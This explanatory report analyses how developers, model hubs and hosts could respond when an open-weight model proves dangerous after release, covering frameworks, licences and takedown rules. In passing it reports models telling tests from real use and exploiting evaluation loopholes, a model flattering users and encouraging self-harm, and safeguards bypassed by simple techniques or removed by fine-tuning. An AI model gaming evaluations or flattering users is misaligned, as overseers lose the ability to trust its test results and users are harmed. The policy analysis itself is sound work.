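# Response plans for open-weight AI models found dangerous after release

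## What can still be done after a model's weights are public

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies other people hold. Companies such as Anthropic instead keep their models' weights private and let people use the models only through an interface the company controls. Someone may later discover that an open-weight model gives serious help to attackers. A response plan, written in advance, sets out what starts a response, who makes the decisions, whom they inform and what they do. Without a plan, people have to settle roles and methods after they have found the danger.

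People usually download open-weight models from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or ModelScope that stores the files. Because the larger models need expensive hardware, many users instead pay a hosting company, also called an inference provider, for access to a model running on the company's computers. Others fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, and share the result as a derivative model.

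The danger at issue is serious uplift, meaning help from a model that makes a person substantially more able to cause grave harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, than they would be without it. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives little uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

Openness has several advantages, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Users can run a model privately, adapt it to a task and rely on it not to change, and researchers can study its internals. But once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, decide who has access or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates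 this with two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found in 2025 that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which is open-weight.

### Why danger may come to light late

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons why dangers are discovered after release. First, testing before release misses some of them because the tools are immature, the range of uses is too broad to cover, and some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems or is misused in inventive ways. Second, models improve after release as people connect them to external tools, set them up to plan and act over many steps, or find better ways of prompting them.

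Testing has become less dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Open weights make this problem worse because users can retrain the model as well as give it tools, so a developer who tests only the released version misses many of the versions people will run. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current fine-tuning methods that suppress harmful capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for worst-case tests of open models that include malicious fine-tuning.

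Evidence of a specific danger can arrive after a model's weights are public, as it did with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 its Chinese developer, Z.ai, warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai released the weights that month. On 30 October Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, reported that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 of computing. Z.ai had warned of the general danger, but evidence of this particular use came about two months after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a worse case, in which people recognise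 that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a late discovery matters depends on what the released models can do. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. The low end comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from technical novice to expert level, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The high end comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a many-step attack unaided. On these, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

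AISI's estimate covers only cyber capability. AISI regards the network results as the weaker evidence and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, so it is not clear that the gap is still narrowing.

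Even if the gap between open and closed models stays constant, open models gain capabilities quickly when the frontier moves fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By July Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had also completed it, in one of ten attempts, in a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days. On average, Kimi K3 reached only step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and the simulation has no active defenders. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into a much better secured network in every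 completed run. If the gap holds, an open model could do the same in 2027, although AISI cautioned in July that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

The safeguards that come with these models offer little resistance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the government testers likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency's account is evidence of cheaper attacks more than of serious uplift. It attributes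 the attackers' falling costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It adds that none of the exploited weaknesses is new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

There is less public evidence on biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Neither test measured whether a person does better with the model than without it.

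### The 2023 framework and its exclusion

The idea of preparing systematically for such discoveries comes mostly from O'Brien and colleagues, who observed in 2023 that very little public work dealt with what to do after a model's release. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where organisations have long kept plans for break-ins, and proposed that AI developers build up a set of five kinds of "deployment corrections", which are restrictions that a developer places on a model already in use.

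- Restrictions on users, such as banning an individual.
- Limits on how often people can use the model.
- Restrictions on its capabilities or features.
- Restrictions on what people may use it for.
- Shutdown.

The process built around these tools has four phases. In preparation, a developer works out how the model could cause a catastrophe, sets thresholds for acting and writes down who does what. During monitoring, the developer gathers data on how the model behaves and how people use it, and sorts real incidents from false alarms. Execution begins when an alarm proves genuine. Staff alert government agencies and other companies, judge the incident's severity, contain it and start on a remedy. In the follow-up, they decide whether the model can safely return, notify customers and find out why nobody caught the problem sooner.

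O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models, calling their proposed restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. They advise developers to keep control of access from the start. In one of their fictional scenarios, the weights of a powerful model leak, and people use it to devise attacks on the filters of a second, closed model, which begins to give out dangerous biological information. The closed model's developer takes it off the market, obtains a copy of the leaked model to train better defences, and later restores service, but nobody tries to recall the leaked model.

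However, the reason for the exclusion applies only to the restrictions, and much of the four-phase process involves none. A developer that has given up control of its weights can still decide in advance what would count as an emergency, keep a list of emergency contacts, warn the people at risk and review what went wrong.

### What is left of the five corrections

A developer that controls access to a model can ban a user or restrict access to approved customers. Once the weights are public, the developer does not know who has them. A hosting company can still ban a customer from its own service. This inconveniences casual abusers, but a banned customer can switch to another host or download the model.

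Frequency limits cap how many prompts, users or applications a model serves in a given time. Again, a host can apply them to its own service, but a person who runs the model privately is limited only by hardware and money, and the amount of money needed can be small. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, compared with roughly $85 with either of the Claude Opus models it used for comparison.

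Restrictions on capabilities include filters that block dangerous outputs, a shorter working memory, and retraining to remove a skill. Filters shipped with open weights help against accidents and unsophisticated users, as AISI notes, but anyone with the weights can switch them off. The developer can retrain the model and publish a safer version, but this doesn't change the old one. More durable protection has to be added before release, so it can't help a developer whose model is already public. In research by AISI, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removing harmful material from the training data was over ten times more effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training.

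A developer can still forbid high-stakes or harmful uses in its licence or usage policy, but to enforce the ban it would need to know who is using the model and for what, and it lacks that information. Only whoever runs the model can cut it off from tools such as a web browser.

The remaining option is shutdown, which in the 2023 framework ranges from withdrawing a model from the market to destroying it, and includes a moratorium on returning it to service. An open-weight developer can close its own paid service, delete the files from its hub page and postpone the next version. Deleting files from a hub or host is a takedown, and copies already downloaded keep working.

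Most of the remaining control therefore belongs to hubs, hosts and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. O'Brien and colleagues concede this in an appendix. They reason that most large-scale use of AI runs on the cloud companies' machines, so those companies could detect harmful use, identify who is behind it when the model is open, and shut it down. They suggest checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, for example more than 1,000 chips for three months. But an attacker who needs $1,000 of computing, as in the Firefox experiments, would be far below such a limit.

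### The actions that remain

Stopping downloads is the most direct step. AISI accepts that nobody can roll back an open release but holds that halting downloads can still slow its spread. The effect depends on how many people already have the files and on what modified versions exist. Casper and colleagues point out that people often modify and redistribute open models many times across several jurisdictions, so deleting the original may leave similar models online under other names.

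A developer can also ask hosting companies to stop serving the model, but it cannot force them to, because each host runs its own copy. Ending service affects people who lack the hardware to run the model themselves, and Casper and colleagues judge that it can make a model much less accessible.

Replacement, the other half of AISI's phrase, means publishing a safer version so that people stop using the harmful one sooner. Ordinary users should switch if the new version is at least as good as the old one, but an attacker who is satisfied with the old one has no reason to.

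These three measures make a dangerous model harder to get. The other two are for cases where attackers already have it, and neither requires control over the weights. One is to warn defenders, such as software makers, infrastructure operators and health agencies, so they can fix the weaknesses the model exploits. The other is law enforcement, which pursues people who misuse the model, perhaps using cloud companies' records.

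### What counts as a response plan

These measures need to happen quickly, which depends on what people have decided beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write down their triggers and thresholds, who is on the response team and who has authority to act, and then to train staff on the plan. Their advice can be adapted to models that can't be withdrawn, giving six tests that distinguish a response plan from a general promise to act responsibly.

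1. A trigger: the document names the finding or event that starts a response, such as a government institute's test result or a confirmed attack.
2. A standard of evidence: it says how sure the people in charge must be, and whose findings count. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of demonstrable evidence that someone has used a model to design a novel dangerous pathogen.
3. A named decision-maker: a particular person or post has the authority to act, with a deputy for when that person is away.
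4. A contact list: staff know whom to reach at the hubs, the hosting companies and the relevant agencies, and how.
5. Actions approved in advance: those on duty can take certain steps without seeking fresh permission.
6. Rehearsal: the people involved have practised.

Another of the 2023 scenarios shows why the third and fifth tests belong on the list. A closed model starts to misbehave at night, while the chief executive and head of security are asleep. The leader of the duty team consults the playbook and shuts the model down without waiting for them. At an open-weight developer, that leader would have to persuade a hub and several hosting companies to act, and that playbook would not bind any of them.

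The standard of evidence is likely to be the hardest part of a response plan for an open-weight developer to write. A closed developer can search its own records for signs of misuse, but an open-weight developer has no records of what people do with the model on their own machines. It depends on security researchers, government testers, journalists or victims to come forward. The response may therefore never begin unless the plan specifies how outsiders can report a finding and who will judge it.

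## What developers of open-weight models have published about responding

An outsider who finds that a released model gives serious uplift may well contact its developer first. The developer's response depends on what it has prepared, and much of that preparation may be internal. The public can check only safety frameworks, which set out how developers test for severe risks and what they do about them; model cards, the technical descriptions that come with a model; and licences. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* both describe an incident response programme, but neither sets out steps for copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

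Developers' documents contain three kinds of promise that are easy to confuse.

- A release commitment is a promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk.
- A service incident plan tells staff what to do when something goes wrong on the company's own systems, where they can ban users or switch the model off.
- A released-weights plan deals with copies the company does not control. It tells staff whom to warn, which hubs and hosting companies to ask for help, and what to publish.

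A company can have strict release rules and a well-trained incident team and still have no plan for released weights.

### The ten main developers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the frameworks that companies publish in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It counted twelve companies with a framework by December 2025, including five of the ten main open-weight developers: Meta, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. METR identified nine elements that the frameworks tend to share, such as capability thresholds, protection of the weights against theft, and conditions for halting deployment. Incident response is not one of the nine, but individual frameworks may still provide for it. Meta added a passage on incidents in April 2026, after METR's comparison.

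Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on METR's list. They may still have plans, because METR counted published frameworks and not internal procedures, and any of the five may have published something since. There is some evidence of what they do before release. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* described Mistral as providing only a framework for moderating user inputs, without further testing of capabilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in an opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models about as capable as OpenAI's gpt-oss within weeks of it, without presenting comparable evaluations. Z.ai later held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, and British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its planned release.

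Google DeepMind says it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if it judges that a model has reached one of its critical capability levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes this commitment. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published it and grades AI companies on safety, found no information on a company framework for reporting serious incidents.

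| Developer | Framework by December 2025 | Known steps before release | Known provisions after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Risk thresholds; tests of retrained versions | Incident programme; updated risk report after a major incident |
| OpenAI | Yes | Risk tiers; worst-case test of gpt-oss | Internal incident plan; updated model report |
| Google | Yes | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment | Aim of informing governments about an unmitigated risk |
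| Microsoft | Yes | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment | Not established |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Deployment safeguards; conditions for halting development | Not established |
| Mistral | Not listed | Moderation of inputs | Not established |
| Alibaba | Not listed | Not established | Not established |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | Not established | Not established |
| Moonshot | Not listed | Government tests of Kimi K3 | Not established |
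| Z.ai | Not listed | Two-week delay of GLM-5.3 for safety work | Not established |

A company may have a plan even where one is marked "not established". But most of the known steps come before release, and the three known provisions for after release mostly concern investigating and reporting.

### What release commitments cover

Meta's framework is an example of a release commitment in practice. The April 2026 version sorts models into three levels by how much they could help cause a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack with mass casualties or the spread of biological weapons. A model is "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to such an outcome. It is "critical" if further development alone could do so, or if releasing it would make a previously impossible attack possible and Meta cannot reduce that risk. All other models are "moderate or lower".

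Meta changed the consequences of these levels in 2026. Previously, a high rating meant "do not release" and a critical rating meant "stop". Meta may now go ahead in either case if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also changed the test for a high rating from whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack to whether it would "substantially contribute to" one, so more models should receive that rating.

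The safeguards are therefore decisive, and an open-weight model's safeguards have to survive retraining by the people who obtain it. Meta accepts this. When it considers releasing weights, it assumes that attackers can continue the model's training, and it trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable it could become. This is a stricter test than trying to trick a finished chatbot. Meta's example of an acceptable result in biology is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the questions in a test set, and at least 40% when the tester uses known tricks to get around its refusals. For open weights, those figures would mean little unless they also held after retraining, because fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply.

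In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges that have a single target and few defences. It counts a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and holds back that deployment until it has run harder tests. Meta confirms the rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic company network without setting off standard alarms, or produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in widely used software.

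Evidence like this can also appear after release, as it did with the Firefox experiments on GLM-5.3. Meta's framework ties such evidence to a decision about deployment, but the developer of an open model cannot reverse that decision after release.

Meta's latest open release shows how important the judgement made before release is. In July 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) placed that closed model at the high level before safeguards, though not for the risk of losing control of it. Meta released it after adding several layers of protection. In October, the company published the weights of the next version, 1.2, as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the software support for retraining that came with it. Any protection that ran on Meta's servers would not have been included with the weights.

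Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received additional safety training and met the thresholds for release in Meta's framework. The announcement does not state a risk level before safeguards. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". It calls the framework the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so some of the April rules may have changed.

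In 2025, *Beyond the Binary* criticised Meta for releasing its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, which did not then commit it to publishing one. Meta now promises to publish a report for each frontier model it releases, open or closed.

Release commitments can also lead a company to keep a model closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta withheld the weights of Muse Wonder, which is more capable than Muse Spark Open, for security and performance reasons.

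### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss is the main example of a developer taking extra care before release because it cannot recall the model afterwards. In July 2025 the company delayed the model for more safety testing. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss under controlled conditions to carry out malicious tasks, then compared how dangerous the result was with existing open and closed models. It concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than what was already available, and released it.

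The design suits an open-weight model because it tests what a determined attacker could make from the weights. An ordinary safety test measures how often the finished model refuses, but people soon remove the refusals. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without them have appeared since its release. These versions do not show that OpenAI's conclusion was wrong, because removing refusals reveals skills the model already has, whereas OpenAI also tried to train it to be harmful.

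OpenAI concluded only that gpt-oss added little to the danger from existing models, not that it was safe. If researchers later find that gpt-oss and those models all give serious uplift, the comparison is no reassurance about any of them.

Finding that gpt-oss is no more capable than a closed model is also less reassuring than finding that it is no more capable than other open models. An attacker using a closed model has to get past its filters and may lose the account, but nobody can ban the user of a private copy of gpt-oss. This difference matters because gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of biological knowledge.

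Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a shifting baseline, under its own internal rules and without outside oversight. Each release raises the baseline of what is already available, so a series of models could each pass the comparison while the total danger grows. This is a fair objection to using the method as a general standard, but a weaker one to running the test at all, because the test gave OpenAI better evidence than ordinary refusal tests could have.

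By OpenAI's own reasoning, even a worst-case test cannot rule out later discoveries. In its governance framework, OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may achieve in real use. A test in July 2025 could include only the methods OpenAI knew of then.

The test also does not establish which new finding would overturn its conclusion, who at OpenAI would decide that it had, or what they would do next. OpenAI could repeat the test as methods improve. Its framework provides for a review every six months of whether to update a model's safety report, but only for its "most capable frontier models". An open model soon stops being in that group as OpenAI releases better ones, while people outside the company keep using and improving it.

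### What incident plans cover

Some frameworks now cover readiness for serious incidents, partly because new laws in California and the European Union require large developers to describe how they handle such incidents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, has a section headed "Serious incident response readiness" and draws mainly on the EU's code of practice. METR offers the template as an example, not a recommendation.

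OpenAI describes its process in more detail than the other company. It has an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It may learn of a potential incident through automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, outside reporting forms, regulators, the press, or a review of activity on or off its own platform. Staff then assess whether it counts as an AI safety incident, decide how severe it is and notify the relevant teams. A response team investigates the cause and extent of the problem and, if necessary, acts to "mitigate and contain" it. The company also considers whether it must report the incident to the authorities or should contact anyone else, and it may hold a review afterwards.

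Meta gives less detail. It says it has a "comprehensive global incident response program" that identifies incidents from internal and external sources and reports critical ones "as appropriate". It names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as responsible for release decisions, but does not say whether they also lead incident response.

The six tests from the previous section give this result for what the two companies have published.

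| Test | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Incidents from internal or external sources; no threshold given | Several listed channels; the threshold is in the internal plan |
| Standard of evidence | None given | Staff assess each case; the criteria are in the internal plan |
| Named decision-maker | Two named posts, for release decisions | Response teams; no post named |
| Contact list | Reports "as appropriate"; no recipients named | Internal teams and authorities; no hubs or hosts named |
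| Actions approved in advance | None listed | "Mitigate and contain"; no specific steps |
| Rehearsal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Neither company's published material fully passes any of the tests. The companies may be better prepared than this suggests, because they have good reasons to keep names and telephone numbers private, and an attacker could exploit an exact threshold if it were published. But a company could disclose that it holds a yearly exercise, or that its plan covers open-weight models, without helping an attacker.

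Other companies have published a little more on some points. The Future of Life Institute reproduces a description in which an AI company mentions escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff across several functions. Keeping staff on call would help meet the third test, because someone would always be available to act. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists a serious incident among the events that may lead the company to test a model again. Retesting does not require control over the weights, so developers of open models could do it too.

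The rest of these plans fits a service much better than a downloaded file. OpenAI can contain an incident in ChatGPT by blocking an account, changing a filter or taking a feature offline. The framework does not specify whether containment for gpt-oss could mean asking hosting companies to stop serving the model, warning software makers, or doing nothing at all. Some of the law also fits services better. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Chinese rules require providers of deep-fake services to remove harmful content and report the incident.

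OpenAI's list of channels is the part most useful for open weights, because it includes reports from outsiders. Someone who found a dangerous use of gpt-oss could presumably report it through a form for outsiders, and OpenAI's staff would have a procedure for judging the report. The company also runs vulnerability disclosure programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, but it lists them among its information security measures, so a researcher could not be sure that they accept reports about what an open model can do.

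### Promises that could apply to released weights

A few promises elsewhere in the frameworks do not require the company to control the model. Meta promises to update its published risk report "promptly" when circumstances change its earlier assessment, and gives a major incident involving the model as an example. Meta promises these reports for both open and closed releases, so this would cover a danger discovered in Muse Spark Open. It is the clearest commitment by either company that could apply to copies already downloaded.

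An updated report could help defenders understand the threat, and it would give hosting companies a reason to act. But Meta sets no deadline beyond "promptly", and a public report is a poor way to deliver an urgent warning. Software makers may need a private warning about a dangerous capability before attackers can read about it.

If a model proves highly skilled at hacking, Meta plans to consider giving special access to defenders, including major software providers and widely used open-source projects, through schemes such as its existing Llama Defender program. Meta presents this as an option when it decides how to deploy a model, but it could also use these contacts to warn defenders early about a model that is already public.

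For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also promises to update a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. For an open-weight model, this record could serve as a list of triggers, written before release by the people who know the model best.

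It is unclear whether any of this applies to gpt-oss. The framework mentions neither gpt-oss nor open weights. It applies to models covered by the Californian and European laws, and that coverage depends partly on how much computing power was used in training. OpenAI also has a separate Preparedness Framework that does not rely on those legal limits, and the company's practices may go further than either document.

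All these promises concern information: a new report, a record of assumptions or, in Google's case, a message to a government. That is a reasonable start, but the frameworks don't include the next step, which is to ask the companies that distribute and run the model to limit access. According to Meta's announcement, people could download Muse Spark Open on the first day from four services (Amazon SageMaker AI, Google Cloud Model Garden, Hugging Face and Microsoft Foundry Models) and use it through seven more, including Together AI and Groq. A plan to limit access would need a named contact and an emergency number at each of the eleven. It would also have to allow for users whom none of these companies can cut off, because people can run the model on their own hardware. Meta advertises that two Apple desktop computers are enough.

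### What a licence can do after release

A licence is legal permission to use, copy and change a model, usually with conditions. Because it applies to every copy, it seems to give the developer some control after release. How much control depends on whether the developer can withdraw the permission, whom it can enforce the terms against, and how quickly it can act.

Many standard software licences do not let a developer withdraw permission after release. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, grants irrevocable copyright permission to anyone who keeps to its terms. If gpt-oss turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could release future models under other terms, but it could not cancel the permission for gpt-oss on that ground. *Beyond the Binary* notes that such licences deal mainly with copyright and redistribution and do not restrict particular uses.

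A developer that writes its own licence can keep more power over how its model is used. Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, which includes limited commercial terms. A custom licence can forbid certain uses and end the permission of a user who breaks the rules. But to stop a hosting company that has kept to every condition, the developer would need a clause that lets it end everyone's permission if researchers discover a danger in the model.

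Enforcing a licence works best against those least likely to use a model for attacks. Hubs, hosting companies and businesses that build products on a model are easy to identify and have reputations to protect, so they will usually take a legal letter seriously, whereas a criminal group running a private copy will not. A breach gives the developer grounds for a legal claim but doesn't disable the copy. Meta's licence expressly prohibited military use of its earlier open models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. *Beyond the Binary* cites this case as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce.

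How quickly a developer can get a model taken down depends on whether the hosting company cooperates. The developer can write to the company within hours, and a willing company can take the model offline the same day. If the company refuses, the developer has to go to court in the right country, and even an urgent order takes time. Derivative models add to the work, because someone has to find each modified copy, identify who published it and show that the licence still applies.

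A licence clause could save some of that time, for example by requiring every hosting company to keep an emergency contact and to suspend the model when the developer gives notice of a specified kind of finding. The clause would bind only companies that accept the licence, and some might refuse to build a business on a model that its developer could order them to switch off. It would also have to be in the licence at release, since a developer cannot count on adding new conditions to copies that people already hold.

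## How model hubs and hosting companies could act, and how far copies spread

Without the developer's agreement, and whatever the licence allows, a model hub or hosting company can stop offering a model because it sets the terms for using its own service. In an emergency, those terms matter more than the licence for anyone who does not yet have a copy.

### What Hugging Face can remove

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company, which runs the main hub for open language models, to remove anything a user has posted, at any time and at its "sole discretion", if it has a concern about it. It can also suspend its services or close an account without notice. It could therefore take down a model within an hour of hearing that it was dangerous, without a court order or proof of harm.

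A separate content policy gives more detail on how the company intends to use these powers. The version in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, part of an independent archive of platforms' rules, is dated April 2025 and was still online in October 2026. It bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal, among other things. After reviewing a report, a Hugging Face team can ask the uploader to change the content, or can itself drop it from the rankings, add a warning tag, disable access or close the account, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*.

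Hugging Face can also ask an uploader to "gate" a high-risk model, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, so that people must request access before downloading the files. Gating would slow casual users and leave a record of who asked, which could help investigators. But it only covers the page where the uploader applies it, and other accounts often offer ungated copies of the model.

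The policy sets no notice period before a removal and no deadline for dealing with a complaint. An uploader who objects can email the company's legal address, and one in the European Union can then go to an outside dispute body. This gives the company a level of discretion that is uncomfortable for businesses that depend on the hub but useful in an emergency, because the appeal comes after the removal.

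Reporting a danger is more awkward because the reports are public. Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide tells users to click "Report the repository" (the folder that holds a model's files), choose a reason such as an ethical or legal issue, and describe the problem, which opens a public discussion. A public discussion is reasonable for a missing licence or a broken file, but a researcher who reported that a model gives good advice on making a pathogen would be telling everyone where to find such a model. The private alternatives are an address for copyright notices and the legal address, which is also the contact point for authorities in EU member states, as ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right* notes. Neither is meant for urgent technical findings.

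There is also some evidence that Hugging Face is slow to enforce its rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the hub whose file names openly advertised pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the content policy. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the European Commission was examining a research report with similar allegations. The hub has more than two million models, and nobody at the company has looked at most of them. A famous model that a government had warned about would get attention much faster, but its lesser-known copies might not.

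### GitHub's narrower grounds

GitHub mainly stores software code, but people also use it to distribute models and the tools for running them. According to the clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, GitHub does not screen what users post but reserves the right to remove content that breaks its terms. Hugging Face can act on a concern alone, even if no terms have been broken.

GitHub's security rules make a breach hard to establish. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy allows "dual-use" content, which both attackers and defenders can use, because security researchers learn from it. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict such content to disrupt an ongoing attack that uses GitHub to deliver malware. Even then, it prefers to put the content behind a login, keeps the restriction temporary where it can, and does not try to purge every copy. A model would not qualify for restriction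 merely because it was very good at writing exploits, or because criminals had already downloaded it from GitHub and were running it on their own machines.

GitHub also has an AI policy, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, which bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, the creation of child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or nonconsensual intimate images. Staff judge what a project is for by its configuration, marketing, documentation and the sites it links to. A general-purpose model with a neutral description would pass, however much it could help an attacker.

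GitHub's *Government Takedown Policy* requires a government's removal request to come from an official agency, identify illegal content and cite the law or court order that makes it illegal. An AI safety institute with an alarming test result but no such law to cite could not file a complete request, though it could report a breach of GitHub's ordinary terms, as any user can. When GitHub accepts a legal request, it tells the affected user, offers an appeal, limits the removal to the relevant country if possible and publishes the request. GitHub does this to expose censorship, and publication does little harm when the content is ordinary, but with a dangerous model it would point people to the file while it was still available in other countries.

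GitHub's appeals process is more orderly than Hugging Face's. Under GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement* policy, users have six months to contest a decision, and a person rules on each appeal. If that person made the original decision and would reject the appeal, a second staff member reviews it.

### How the hubs treat copies of a model

GitHub has worked out what to do about copies only for copyright complaints. A user can "fork" someone else's repository, which copies it to the user's own account. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, named after the US law on online copyright, does not automatically extend a takedown to forks, because their owners may have changed them or may have a right to use them. The person who complains has to check the forks and list them. When the original and its forks total more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable them all if that person swears that a representative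 sample infringes to the same extent as the original.

GitHub uses this procedure on a large scale. In 2025 it processed 2,661 notices that affected 47,228 repositories, or about 18 per notice, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. GitHub removed nearly half of those repositories in August and November, which suggests that a few bulk complaints targeted projects with many forks. A hub with a settled rule for removing related copies can therefore take down thousands of them quickly.

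A developer could seldom use existing copyright takedown procedures to remove a dangerous model. The developer has to declare, under penalty of perjury, that each copy is unauthorised. Under a permissive licence such as the one OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, most copies are authorised. The user who posted the copy can also send a counter-notice, after which GitHub restores the content unless the developer goes to court within 10 to 14 days.

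Under Hugging Face's terms, anyone who makes a repository public gives every other user a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use and redistribute its contents through the hub. If the uploader later closes the account, Hugging Face tries to delete the uploader's own repositories within 90 days but leaves the copies that other users have made. The company could still remove those copies under its general discretion, but it would first have to find them.

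### No hub rule is about dangerous capability as such

Neither hub's rules list serious uplift as a ground for removal. Hugging Face's clause on malicious code comes fairly close. As quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, it makes content "subject to immediate action" if it is designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The clause fits a model trained for crime, but it fits general-purpose models badly because almost any capable coding model can produce malicious code if a user gets past its refusals. Applied literally, the clause would remove the hub's best models.

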